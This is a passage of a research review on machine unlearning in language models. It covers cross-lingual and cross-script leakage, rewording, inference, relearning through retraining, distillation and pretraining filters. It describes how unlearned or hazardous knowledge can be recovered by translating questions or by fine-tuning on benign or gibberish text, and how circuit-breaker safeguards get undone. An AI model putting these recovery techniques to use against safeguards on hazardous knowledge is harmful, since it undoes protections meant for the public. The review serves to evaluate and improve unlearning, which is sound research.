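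The effect on other languages also depends on which language is used for unlearning. Unlearning in Chinese lowered the five-language model's scores in the other languages by only 11 to 18 points, while unlearning in English lowered its scores by 45 points in German and 49 in Turkish.

Unlearning in a language can affect a model that can barely answer questions in it. A model that had learned the facts only in Turkish answered just 11% of the English questions, yet unlearning in English cut its score on the Turkish questions from 99% to 44%. Xiang and colleagues conclude that questions in the two languages reach the same internal representation. A simpler explanation is that the model may have learned to avoid the right answers whenever it saw one of the two authors' names. Learning to say "I don't know" in response to those names can't be the whole explanation, because gradient ascent and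 NPO, which don't train a model to claim ignorance, produced drops of 79 and 60 points in similar runs.

Unlearning tended to spread more between pairs of languages where telling the model to reply in the language it had learned in had helped more (a correlation of 0.50). This is consistent with a shared representation but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

### What three methods left in 174 languages

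Skow and colleagues tested more languages and compared each unlearned model with a reference model, so their results can be expressed as residual access. They used RMU, GradDiff and SimNPO. GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain term. SimNPO is a version of NPO that adjusts for answer length and does not compare the answer's probability with its value before unlearning.

Each model learned the facts in one language and then underwent unlearning in that language. The researchers stopped each run once it had removed at least 95% of the model's advantage in that language, since a method could otherwise look more thorough just because it ran longer. The table gives the average residual access and the share of other languages in which unlearning removed at least 90% of the advantage.

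| Method | Question and answer in the training language | Only the question in another language | Both in another language | Languages with at least 90% removed | Left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.8% | 9.0% | 18.2% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| GradDiff | 0.3% | 3.6% | −10.5% | 71.1% | 26.2% |
| RMU | −0.2% | 8.9% | 36.5% | 18.0% | 75.4% |

Changing only the question's language recovered little. Before unlearning, this had given models a large advantage, but all three methods removed more than 90% of it, probably because the correct answer was still the text that unlearning had made improbable. When the answer was in another language too, a much larger share of the advantage survived under SimNPO and RMU. These percentages are relative to each route's advantage before unlearning, so 9% of a large advantage can be more than 18% of a small one.

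RMU left the most knowledge accessible in other languages, although it looked perfect in the training language, perhaps because a translation produces internal states that the training never disturbed. GradDiff did best, with a negative average, but the answer remained accessible in some languages. In the worst one, about a quarter of the advantage was left.

RMU's unlearning worked least well in Russian in 27 of the 70 models that Skow and colleagues compared, so a test in Russian would often have exposed the problem. For SimNPO, the most common worst language was Kannada, which is spoken in southern India, but it came last in only five models, all of them Llama. A test in a few major languages could easily miss the language in which SimNPO worked least well.

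The languages that gained the most from fine-tuning also tended to lose the most in unlearning, with median rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.99 when only the question changed language. This doesn't by itself show that unlearning follows the same paths as learning, because the gain and the loss are both calculated from the same score after fine-tuning, and a language with more to lose can lose more. Skow and colleagues point out that the correlation also doesn't show that forgetting was more complete in those languages.

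Probabilities also don't show what a model will write. Skow and colleagues checked the responses of models that had learned the facts in six languages and then unlearned them with SimNPO in three. Another model judged the responses in all six languages. Roughly half revealed at least part of a forgotten fact, and between a quarter and a third revealed all of it.

### Unlearning in more languages

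The obvious remedy is to unlearn the facts in every language the model learned them in. Across nine models with six languages each, Skow and colleagues found that after unlearning in English alone, 55% of responses were still complete answers. Unlearning in all six languages reduced this to 14%, but the share of gibberish rose from 3% to 17%. Unlearning in every language also requires translating the forget set into each one, and a company deleting one person's details is unlikely to commission 174 translations.

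If a developer can use only a few languages for unlearning, the choice affects how much access remains in the others. In a set of mostly languages with little training text, the worst three left about twice as much residual access in the remaining languages as the best three. Picking the three that worked best individually was unreliable, perhaps because they tended to reduce access in the same other languages. Skow and colleagues' method, COVER, chooses languages by how similarly the model represents harmless sentences and their translations. Compared with the average choice, it reduced residual access in the languages left out by 8% to 27% on new TOFU forget sets, and by at most 6% on real news articles with human translations.

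### Forgetting that spreads too far

*Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Shao, Jin and colleagues, September 2026) presents a benchmark that seems at first to contradict these results. The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B real facts, in ten languages, about events after its release. They paired each topic to be forgotten with a similar one to be kept, such as Hurricane Helene with Hurricane Milton, both from 2024. Using six methods, they then made the model unlearn the first topic in each pair in one language at a time, and asked about it in all ten.

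Before unlearning, the model's answers had an average ROUGE score of 0.77, compared with 0.21 for a reference model that had learned only the facts to be kept. After unlearning in one language, scores in the other nine languages averaged between 0.04 and 0.16, depending on the method. Shao and colleagues call this incomplete forgetting because scores were even lower in the language of unlearning. But every method went too far, because average scores in the other languages fell below the reference model's. For SimNPO, the average residual access in those languages was (0.164 − 0.208) / (0.766 − 0.208), or about −0.08, on a scale where 0 matches the reference model and 1 matches the model before unlearning.

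After SimNPO, the model still scored 0.78 in the language of unlearning on the facts it should have kept, but its score on them in the other languages fell from 0.76 to 0.43. A model that unlearned Helene in Thai might therefore also fail on questions about Milton in French. So part of what looks like forgetting in other languages was a general loss of the ability to answer such questions there.

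In Xiang and colleagues' five-language model, by contrast, unlearning in one language lowered the scores for retained facts in other languages by no more than about two points. The difference may come from the strength of the unlearning. Xiang and colleagues unlearned two authors at a time, while Shao and colleagues unlearned hundreds of facts with a learning rate two to ten times as high. Gentle unlearning seems to leave facts accessible in other languages, while forceful unlearning seems to block access to them partly by damaging the model. The two studies used different models and data, so this is only a plausible reading. Even so, a low score on a translated question is hard to interpret without a matching score for facts the model was supposed to keep.

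Even with this much damage, the model could sometimes still answer in a language other than the one used for unlearning. When Shao and colleagues unlearned in Bengali, using a form of gradient ascent with a retain term, the model still scored 0.52 on English questions. Unlearning in English with the same method left a score of 0.01 in Bengali. The average across all language pairs, 0.14, obscures this difference.

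Telling the model to reply in a different language from the question lowered the average score for forgotten facts from 0.066 to 0.024. Xiang and colleagues' experiment showed a 61-point gain because their model had learned the facts only in English and the instruction told it to use English. Shao and colleagues' model had learned the facts in every language, so switching languages only made the task harder. Scores for retained facts also fell.

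Shao and colleagues also tried to make a model forget facts in one language and keep them in the other nine. None of the six methods worked. In a typical failure, scores in the languages that should have been unaffected fell from 0.81 to 0.18.

The other benchmark, from January 2026, provides weaker evidence. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) translated TOFU into Chinese, Hindi, Italian and Spanish and reported that most methods failed in languages other than the one used for unlearning. But gradient ascent and several other methods also failed when both the unlearning and the test were in English, so their results can't show whether forgetting spreads to other languages. The only method that passed across languages was Lizzo and Heck's own, which looks for the directions in the weights tied to a set of facts and removes them.

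Their description of TOFU's statistical test is also puzzling. They write that it compares the unlearned model with the original one and that a high p-value means success, but a high p-value in that comparison would mean that unlearning had no detectable effect. TOFU's test compares the unlearned model with a reference model, so the error may be in their description and not in the experiment.

Two of Lizzo and Heck's findings agree with the other studies. Forgetting spread better from English to other languages than in the opposite direction. Unlearning in several languages together also improved forgetting in whichever language was left out.

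### The same sentence in another script

Translation changes the words, the grammar and the script together. With Hindi, researchers can change only the script, because people write it in both Devanagari and Latin letters. The two versions of a question sound the same when read aloud, but a language model receives completely different tokens.

In their Hindi example, Skow and colleagues used questions in Latin letters for unlearning and kept all the answers in Devanagari. One question was which genre Kalkidan Abera, another invented author, mainly writes in. Unlearning reduced the probability of the correct answer to almost zero when they asked in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when they asked in Devanagari.

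Skow and colleagues don't give the reference model's probability for this question, but its value hardly affects the result. Residual access would be 97% (0.955 / 0.984) if that probability were close to zero and still 94% if it were as high as 0.5, so almost all of the original advantage remained.

The training had weakened the connection between one written form of the question and the answer, but left the other form's connection almost untouched. It had not made the model avoid the answer in general, since the correct answer was the same string of tokens in both tests. A person who had forgotten which genre Abera writes in would not remember it when shown the question in a different alphabet.

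Skow and colleagues carried out 16 runs with two model families, using SimNPO or RMU to unlearn in one script or the other. Unlearning had a much stronger effect when the test used the same script. The log-probability of the answer fell further in that script than in the other, by an average of 6.05 for SimNPO and 8.26 for RMU, which is equivalent to dividing the probability by about 420 and 3,900 respectively.

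The form of the question mattered far less with Lizzo and Heck's method, which acts on the weights directly, than with SimNPO and RMU. Unlearning in English carried over better to Hindi in Latin letters than to Hindi in Devanagari, and the pattern was similar for Chinese. Unlearning in romanised Hindi also carried over to Devanagari better than unlearning in English did. So a shared language helps unlearning carry over even when the script changes, at least with this method.

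### The same question in other words

Rewording a question within one language is a smaller change than translating it. Skow and colleagues reworded the English TOFU questions using up to 25 types of grammatical change and tested each type separately. For a question about the name of an author born in Baku on a certain date, the probability of the correct answer after unlearning was 0.827 with one wording and 0.621 with another. Someone who tested only the second wording would have underestimated how much the model retained.

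Unlearning doesn't necessarily cause such differences. Some wordings may work better with a model from the start, perhaps because they resemble its fine-tuning data. Skow and colleagues compared types of rewording in pairs and counted how often each gave the correct answer a higher probability than the other did. Changing a modal verb (a word such as "can" or "could") ranked first after unlearning with SimNPO, with the higher probability in 68% of its comparisons, down from 78% before unlearning. The types in second and third place gained only about four percentage points each, and the comparisons involved at most 92 questions.

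Shao and colleagues found that rewording recovered almost nothing. They used one wording of each question for the unlearning and tested three others. Average scores on the new wordings ranged from 3.7 percentage points below the score on the original to 1.6 points above it. Much of the disagreement between the two studies may come from what they measured. Skow and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer, which can vary a lot without changing what the model writes, whereas Shao and colleagues scored the written answers. Shao and colleagues also used more forceful unlearning, which may have removed ways of recovering the answer that gentler unlearning would have left.

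Rewording the questions had a greater effect on scores for the facts that the model was supposed to keep. Those scores changed by as much as 20.7 points in the language used for unlearning. A developer who checks retained knowledge only with the original questions could therefore overestimate how much has survived.

### Facts a model can work out

A model may also give a forgotten answer by inferring it from other facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Harry Potter novels. A model that has unlearned that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it if it retains the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly Weasley.

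Inference of this kind doesn't show that unlearning failed, at least when the unlearned model is compared with a reference model. A model that had never read that Ron and Ginny are siblings, but had read about their parents, could reach the same conclusion. Residual access allows for this, because the reference model's probability already reflects whatever that model can infer. Someone who wants a private detail to be impossible to find out would have reason to apply a stricter standard.

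The experiments with TOFU mostly avoid the problem because the forget set contains everything the model has learned about an author. The retained facts concern other invented people, so they give the model little from which to infer the answers. When Xiang and colleagues' model still answered 92% of the Chinese questions, it must have been recalling the facts.

Wang and colleagues studied facts that can be inferred from other facts in many ways. They mapped the relationships in the novels and kept only those that the model under test could identify in multiple-choice questions. For Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, they then picked the 100 facts with the most paths, where a path is a set of other facts that together imply the target. A path's confidence is the model's confidence in the fact it is least sure of, so if a model is 90% confident of one fact and 60% confident of another, the path gets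 60%.

The main score measures how much unlearning weakens these paths, from 0 (unaffected) to 1 (all broken). When the researchers unlearned only the target facts, using NPO with a retain term, the score was 0.56 for Qwen and 0.39 for Gemma. Much of the supporting knowledge survived, but some was damaged even though the researchers hadn't targeted it. Without the retain term, Qwen's score rose to 0.79, because unlearning a relationship also disrupted many of the facts around it.

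Unlearning the supporting facts too is the direct remedy, but it can do a lot of damage. With NPO and a retain term, it raised Gemma's score to almost 1, but Gemma then gave its original answer on only 20% of neighbouring facts, compared with 93% when it had unlearned only the targets. Wang and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of facts that breaks every path they have found, with facts weighted more heavily the more confident the model is of them. In the Weasley example, it would be enough to remove the link between the parents and one of the two children. With this approach, Gemma kept 84% of its answers on neighbouring facts, but its score was only 0.58.

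These scores show only whether the supporting facts survived, because Wang and colleagues tested each fact with its own multiple-choice question. They did not check how often the unlearned models put the facts together to infer that Ron and Ginny were siblings. They also could not compare the models with a reference model, because that would have required pretraining Qwen and Gemma again without the target facts.

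## Training an unlearned model again

Rewording a question doesn't change the model's weights, so it can retrieve a fact only in ways that unlearning didn't block. Further training changes the weights and can restore the blocked ways, even if the tester doesn't know what they were. This makes further training the strictest test in common use. It is also realistic, since anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, and some companies let customers fine-tune models whose weights they keep private.

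The drawback of retraining is that it can also teach the model the fact being tested. If a tester fine-tunes a model on the statement that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction and the model then gives that answer, the tester can't tell whether the fact survived unlearning or was learned again.

### Separating recovery from new learning

Testers can avoid teaching the answer by splitting the forgotten facts into two groups. They check that nobody could work out the second group from the first, then retrain the model on the first and ask about the second. They can also retrain the model on unrelated text, such as encyclopaedia articles or even gibberish. In either case, they should retrain the reference model the same way, because some of the improvement may come from practice with the question format.

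Suppose a model has unlearned 500 facts about fictitious authors. A tester retrains it on 400 of them and tests it on the other 100. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25% right.

| Score | Original model | Unlearned model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 held-out facts, before retraining | 88% | 26% | 25% |
| 400 retraining facts, after retraining | 99% | 98% | 97% |
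| 100 held-out facts, after retraining | 90% | 70% | 31% |

All three models did well on the 400 facts because the retraining gave them the answers. On the held-out facts, the unlearned model gained 44 points, but the reference model gained six from the same training, so not all of the 44 points can count as recovery. Applying the formula for residual access to the scores after retraining gives (70 − 31) / (90 − 31), or 66%, so about two-thirds of the original advantage was still recoverable.

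The tester could instead retrain both models on the facts being tested and compare how quickly they learn. If the unlearned model reaches 90% after 50 updates and the reference model after 200, the savings are (200 − 50) / 200, or 75%. Both models learned the answers from this training, but something in the unlearned model made the answers easier to learn.

### Training on some facts and testing others

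Deeb and Roger (2024) proposed the test with held-out facts in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They wanted to detect removal in a strict sense. In their example, if unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the weights should be the same, apart from random variation, as if it had been founded in 1949.

Deeb and Roger used Llama 3 8B and several sets of facts, including the years of major events in the 20th century. To unlearn the facts, they tried RMU, GradDiff (gradient ascent with a retain term) and training on incorrect answers, and limited the strength of each so that scores on retained subjects fell by no more than 5%. They divided each set into five parts of 157 questions, retrained the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. They used plain sentences for the unlearning and multiple-choice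 questions for the retraining and the test.

For facts learned in pretraining, the retrained models scored at least 88% as high as the original model did after the same retraining. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, the model recovered most of the dates.

The figure of 88% is a ratio of raw scores, so it includes correct guesses. In the invented example, the same ratio would be 78% for the unlearned model (70 / 90) and 34% for the reference model, even though the reference model has nothing to recover. If an original model scores 65%, a ratio of 88% means the retrained model scores 57%. It then has about 80% of the original's advantage over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge.

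Deeb and Roger also checked their test on one model that had never seen the facts and another in which they knew the facts were hidden, and it gave the right result for both. They made up names and birth years so that no fact could be inferred from another. When they retrained the first model on some of the birth years, its best accuracy on the rest was 31.2%, close to guessing. They taught the second model the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then used only the second half for unlearning. Its accuracy on the forgotten birth years fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%.

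One exception was birthdays the model had learned by ordinary fine-tuning, for which GradDiff and training on incorrect answers left a ratio below 35%. Since the original model can't score above 100%, the retrained models must also have scored below 35%, hardly better than the model that had never seen the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuned facts are easier to remove because fine-tuning changes a model only superficially. If so, tests on invented authors make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for facts from pretraining.

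That exception may depend on how the unlearning was done. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, repeated the test with more methods, including their own, KUnBR. The table shows their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which originally scored 63.2% on the years of events and 99.3% on the birthdays.

| Method | Events: after unlearning | After retraining | Birthdays: after unlearning | After retraining |
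|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.9% | 50.6% | 23.5% | 87.2% |
| GradDiff | 25.9% | 68.3% | 64.9% | 80.2% |
| RMU | 24.2% | 68.3% | 36.3% | 88.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 18.3% | 65.8% | 61.7% | 73.8% |
| NPO | 26.5% | 67.7% | 71.3% | 78.3% |
| KUnBR | 25.9% | 36.0% | 36.9% | 43.9% |

In this version, GradDiff and training on incorrect answers hardly removed the birthdays, and gradient ascent hid them so superficially that retraining restored nearly all of them. Fine-tuned facts are therefore not always easy to remove. For the events, the results for most methods match Deeb and Roger's finding. Several retrained models scored above the original's 63.2%, presumably because retraining also gave them practice at this kind of question. For a fair comparison, the original model needs the same retraining.

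### Loosely related text

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether retraining a model on text that only touched on a subject could bring back an unlearned answer. One of TOFU's invented authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, wrote "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". After gradient ascent, a small model asked to complete the list of his books gave "Tensor Law" instead of the second title. Hu and colleagues retrained it on questions and answers that mentioned only the first book, and it produced "Le Petit Sultan" again. Nobody could guess that title, so it must have come from the weights.

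After light unlearning, this kind of retraining recovered more than 70% of the missing titles and names. Longer unlearning made recovery harder. Success on TOFU also declined after about 40 retraining updates, perhaps because the new text had started to overwrite what was left.

To study the mechanism, Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorise long lists of common first names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark". They used unlearning to stop it from producing the pair, then retrained it on lists that ended at "Anthony". The retraining lists never included "Mark", but its probability after "Anthony" still rose. When the original data contained seven copies of the pair, the model produced "Mark" every time after 17 updates. With three copies it did so 23% of the time, and with one copy it never did. Hu and colleagues argue that unlearning makes each word of a text less probable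 but leaves the associations between words in place, so a model retrained to produce the start of a text can also produce the rest.

They then varied the retraining text. The model produced the pair "Anthony" and "Mark" again 20% of the time after retraining on lists of women's names and 9% of the time after retraining on gibberish, compared with 0% without retraining. Gibberish can't have taught the model anything about the pair, so even in that 9% of cases the model must have recovered what it had learned before.

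### Shared topic or shared sentence form

These results suggested that retraining works better the closer its topic is to the forgotten material. A later benchmark called BLUR, by some of the same researchers, appeared to confirm this. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found a flaw in the comparison in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026). BLUR trained each model for one pass through its text, and the texts differed in length, so some models received more updates than others. When Yoon and colleagues gave every model the same number of updates and took its best score during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For questions about Harry Potter, paragraphs of "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin filler, worked about as well as text about him.

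Those scores measure overlap with the original model's wording, so they can also rise when a damaged model starts writing ordinary sentences again. Yoon and colleagues' main experiment avoids this problem by counting only answers that contain an invented author's exact full name.

Yoon and colleagues used TOFU and made a model unlearn ten authors. The test questions gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. One retraining set had other questions about the same authors, such as which city Al-Kuwaiti was born in. The other had questions in the same form as the test questions but about different authors, such as one asking for the full name of an author born in Taipei.

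The questions with the same form, which were about different authors, were much more effective. After 50 updates of gradient ascent, retraining on them recovered the names within a few updates, while retraining on questions about the same authors recovered none. This is surprising because only the questions about the same authors contained the missing names. The reference model recovered no names with either set at any point in the retraining, so the names the unlearned models recovered must have come from their earlier training.

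Yoon and colleagues explain the result by separating an answer into the name and the standard phrase that introduces it. During unlearning, the phrase became improbable much faster than the name did. The model had mainly learned to avoid sentences of the form "The full name of the author is", and it could still produce the name once retraining made such sentences probable again. This resembles the result with "Anthony" and "Mark".

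The experiment doesn't fully separate wording from task, because the effective retraining set also gave the model practice in naming authors from their biographical details. A set that asked for other authors' names in different words would show how much the wording contributes. The remedy Yoon and colleagues propose is some evidence that it does. Before unlearning, they had GPT-4o reword the forget set's questions in many ways, so the model couldn't rely on avoiding one standard phrase. After 50 updates of unlearning, retraining on the other authors no longer recovered the names. Unlearning also did less damage to other knowledge, because it took fewer updates.

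### Methods built to resist retraining

Guo and colleagues designed KUnBR on the theory that most methods change only a few layers, which then block knowledge stored elsewhere. KUnBR first applies GradDiff to the whole model. It then finds the groups of layers that respond most strongly to the forget set, puts each group into a copy of the original model, and trains only that group to unlearn. The rest of the copy still works normally, so it can't block the knowledge stored in that group.

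On the years of events, retraining raised KUnBR's score to only 36.0%, far below the scores of the other methods. Its advantage was smaller in some tests with another model, Zephyr 7B. On the birthdays, retraining raised that model's score from 26.8% to 47.1%, about the same final score as with GradDiff. On general-knowledge questions, the Llama model scored 16.5% after KUnBR and 28.0% after retraining. Guessing gives 25%, so the model seems to have learned to avoid correct answers, and retraining may only have undone that.

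A method that resists one form of retraining may fail against another. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, which makes fine-tuning harder by adding noise to a model's internal states for the forgotten material. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much of that material as they got by fine-tuning the original model. A developer who tries only a few settings could easily conclude, wrongly, that such a method works.

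Image generators show a similar range. In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) used only a few pictures of a visual concept to retrain models that had unlearned it. One model that had unlearned parachutes soon drew them much as before. Other unlearning methods resisted retraining for longer, but the two that resisted best in the main comparison also left models producing much worse pictures in general. These two methods' resistance may come from damage to the whole model.

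### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tests the strictest definition of success. The researchers trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a reference model on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the reference model's next-token probabilities on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. By any test based on outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean.

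When Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. They found the same with a model that had learned arithmetic and then unlearned multiplication and division. A model can therefore match its reference model in everything it writes and still have large savings.

They also trained a third model, which started from random weights, to reproduce the reference model's outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. This suggested a remedy, which is to apply an ordinary unlearning method and then distill the unlearned model, meaning train a fresh model to imitate it. The fresh model is trained only on the unlearned model's outputs, so it doesn't learn what remains in the old weights but no longer shows in those outputs.

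Lee and colleagues distilled unlearned models into fresh ones after using GradDiff, RMU and a method that makes a model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. Distillation slowed relearning in every case, and in some cases the fresh model relearned almost as slowly as one trained without the forgotten material. It worked least well after RMU had been used to unlearn multiplication and division. A fresh model can pick up whatever knowledge the unlearned model still expresses, and the RMU model could still answer 6.8% of those problems, compared with 1.3% for the uncertainty method. RMU had also damaged addition and subtraction more.

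Training a fresh model costs almost as much as pretraining. Lee and colleagues' cheaper version, UNDO, only partly erases the old weights before distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The weights stay as they are when α is 0, and the model starts from scratch when α and β are both 1. In one of the main comparisons, α was 0.6 and β was 0.1, so each weight kept 40% of its value and received a little noise. Higher values of α made relearning slower but required more distillation to repair the model. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% as much computing power.

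Results were weaker for Gemma 2 2B, a released model from which Lee and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge. UNDO slowed relearning, but the model scored 4.88% lower on average on a general-knowledge test, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers think they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining data.

### Models that never read the material

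If a developer removes unwanted text before pretraining, the model has nothing to unlearn. It is close to a reference model, apart from any documents the filter missed, and developers can use it as a standard for how slowly an unlearned model should relearn the removed material.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text on a hazardous area of biology. Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, which amounted to 8% to 9% of documents. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted retraining on the forbidden subject for 10,000 updates and about 300 million tokens. Existing safeguards added after pretraining usually failed within a few hundred updates.

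O'Brien and colleagues also retrained their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models gained no knowledge of the subject. But the retraining quickly undid circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that redirects a model's internal states when it processes forbidden text. Since the articles didn't teach the subject, the models protected by circuit breaking must already have contained the knowledge.

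After filtering, the models could still understand the subject when they read about it. They usually answered a question correctly when given a passage that contained the answer. Models that had also undergone circuit breaking did not, but retraining and supplying the passage together defeated every safeguard the researchers tried.

The size of filtering's advantage depends on the filtering method. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiments, the largest model needed 13 times as much retraining after filtering that replaced individual medical tokens as it did after unlearning with RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after filtering that removed whole documents. RMU's disadvantage grew with model size. Before retraining, the RMU model was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered ones, but its errors fell steeply almost as soon as retraining began.

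In a later paper, *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models that relearn medical text more slowly than models trained with filtering alone. They filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data and followed every 50 ordinary updates with one update of gradient ascent on some of the rejected documents. They measured relearning speed by how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

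| Model with about 1 billion parameters | Tokens of retraining needed |
|---|---|
| Filtered documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtered documents, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtered tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtered documents with gradient ascent during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Retraining took about 20 times as long after gradient ascent during pretraining as after filtering alone, compared with about three times as long in the smallest models. Gradient ascent barely affected performance on general text but somewhat reduced it on biology, the subject closest to what was unlearned. Even 2.09 million tokens of retraining is only about 0.01% of the text used in pretraining, so by this measure all of these models could be retrained quickly.

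Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed only 0.10 million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 300 million. However, the two studies used different models and different measures. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well their model predicted medical text, which depends partly on style and vocabulary that a model can pick up quickly. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions that required specific facts.

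The other complication is that a model's weights can be rewritten so that all its outputs stay the same but it learns at a different speed. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) did this to O'Brien and colleagues' models. In a short test of 293 updates, a rewritten filtered model learned its training questions as well as the unfiltered one did (69.3% and 68.9%). They also made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. They conclude that filtering itself may give little or no protection.

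That conclusion goes further than the test supports. The scores matched on questions in the training data, where a model can memorise the answers. On other questions, the unfiltered model scored 60% and the rewritten filtered model 54%, although the results varied enough between runs that this difference is uncertain. The test also ran for far fewer updates than O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000. It does show that a difference in speed over a few hundred updates is weak evidence about what two models know.

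### What quick or slow relearning can prove

Evidence that knowledge survived unlearning is strongest when the retrained model produces specific facts that weren't in the retraining data and that nobody could guess, and the reference model doesn't produce them after the same training. The facts about ten forgotten authors in Yoon and colleagues' experiment meet this standard. The reference model had learned about 190 other authors in the same format, so it differed from the unlearned model only in what it had read about those ten.

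Savings alone are harder to interpret, because a model can relearn a subject quickly without having kept any particular fact about it. A model that once read medical text may have kept the vocabulary and typical sentence structure of medicine, which would speed up retraining even if every fact about every disease were gone. Rathi and Radford's comparison can't separate retained facts from this general knowledge. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model leaves a similar uncertainty, since it may have kept Korean grammar, spelling or particular words. Keeping any of these counts as a failure if a developer wants the model to lose a whole language or field, but deleting one personal detail doesn't require removing general knowledge of how biographies are written.

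Slow relearning doesn't prove ignorance either. Glarou and Jaggi's model relearned medicine more slowly than a model that had never been trained on the medical documents, so something in its training must have made medicine harder to learn. A developer worried about misuse may want exactly that, but someone who has asked for their data to be deleted might object that the unusual slowness is itself a trace of the data, much like a negative residual access.

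Facts can also survive without producing any savings. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. Rosati and colleagues give a mathematical example in which even retraining on the fact itself barely helps to reveal it. Their model is a single number that starts at 0, and the fact it learns is either +1 or −1. Suppose each update moves the number a tenth of the way towards its target. If the fact is +1, one update takes the number to 0.1, and 20 updates on unrelated examples then pull it back to about 0.012. Relearning the fact to within 0.1 of the target takes 22 updates from there, the same as from 0, so the savings are zero. But the number is still positive, so anyone who looked at it could tell that the fact was +1.

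## Looking inside the model for what it no longer says

Retraining shows what a model can recover after its weights change. With an open model, researchers can also record the model's internal states while it processes a question and look for the missing answer there. In theory, they might find it, because suppressing an answer is often the easiest way for training to satisfy an unlearning objective.

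### Why a change near the output can be enough

A language model's final layer gives every possible next token a score, which the model then converts to a probability, with higher scores giving higher probabilities. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of the forgotten answer, and so does the unlikelihood penalty, which the selective-loss experiments applied to high-risk tokens. The slope of each loss shows how strongly one update pushes the answer's score down.

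In the table, p is the answer's current probability and p₀ is its probability before unlearning. The formulas for gradient ascent and NPO are for a one-token answer and follow from the losses that Zhang and colleagues give. The numbers are calculated with p₀ = 0.95 and β = 0.1, where β is a setting in NPO.

| Method | Loss | Push on the answer's score | At p = 0.95 | At p = 0.006 | At p = 0.000001 |
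|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | log p | 1 − p | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Unlikelihood penalty | −log(1 − p) | p | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.000001 |
| NPO | (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β) | (1 − p) × 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β) | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

Gradient ascent pushes harder as the answer becomes less likely. The push from the unlikelihood penalty equals p, the answer's probability, so it almost disappears once the answer is improbable. NPO's push also fades in the end, but much more slowly. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of updates, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

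All three losses depend on the answer's probability and nothing else inside the model. Suppose a model gives "historical" a probability of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, as the next word in an answer about Carmen Montenegro's genre. Lowering the word's score by 8 divides the odds by e⁸, or about 2,981, which leaves a probability of about 0.006. Training on this answer with the unlikelihood penalty would then almost stop.

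Changing only the final layer can do this. The model computes the score for "historical" by multiplying each number in its last internal state, r, by the matching weight in that word's list, w, and adding up the results. Replacing w with w − 8r/|r|², where |r| is the length of r, lowers the score by exactly 8 for this question. The earlier layers and all the internal states stay the same, so putting the old w back would restore the answer.

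The same edit affects other questions only to the extent that their last states overlap with r. For a question with 5% overlap, the score for "historical" falls by 0.4. A retain term penalizes edits that disturb other answers. A narrow edit near the output may disturb fewer of them than a change to early layers, which many kinds of text depend on, so suppression can incur little penalty.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* proves a more general result. If a change in the internal state raises every token's score by the same amount, the probabilities don't change, so information stored along that direction is invisible in the output. The theorem covers directions that are nearly invisible, where ε measures how unevenly a step along the direction changes the scores. It sets a lower limit on the information about a fact in the last internal state and an upper limit on the information about it in the output.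 The two limits depend on different parts of the model.

For example, suppose the fact shifts the state along this direction with a variance of 3, random noise adds a variance of 1, and both follow a bell curve. The state then holds at least ½ log₂(1 + 3) = 1 bit of information about the fact, the amount needed to answer a question with two equally likely answers. If ε is 0.1, the output holds at most 0.1² × 3 = 0.03 nats, or about 0.04 bits.

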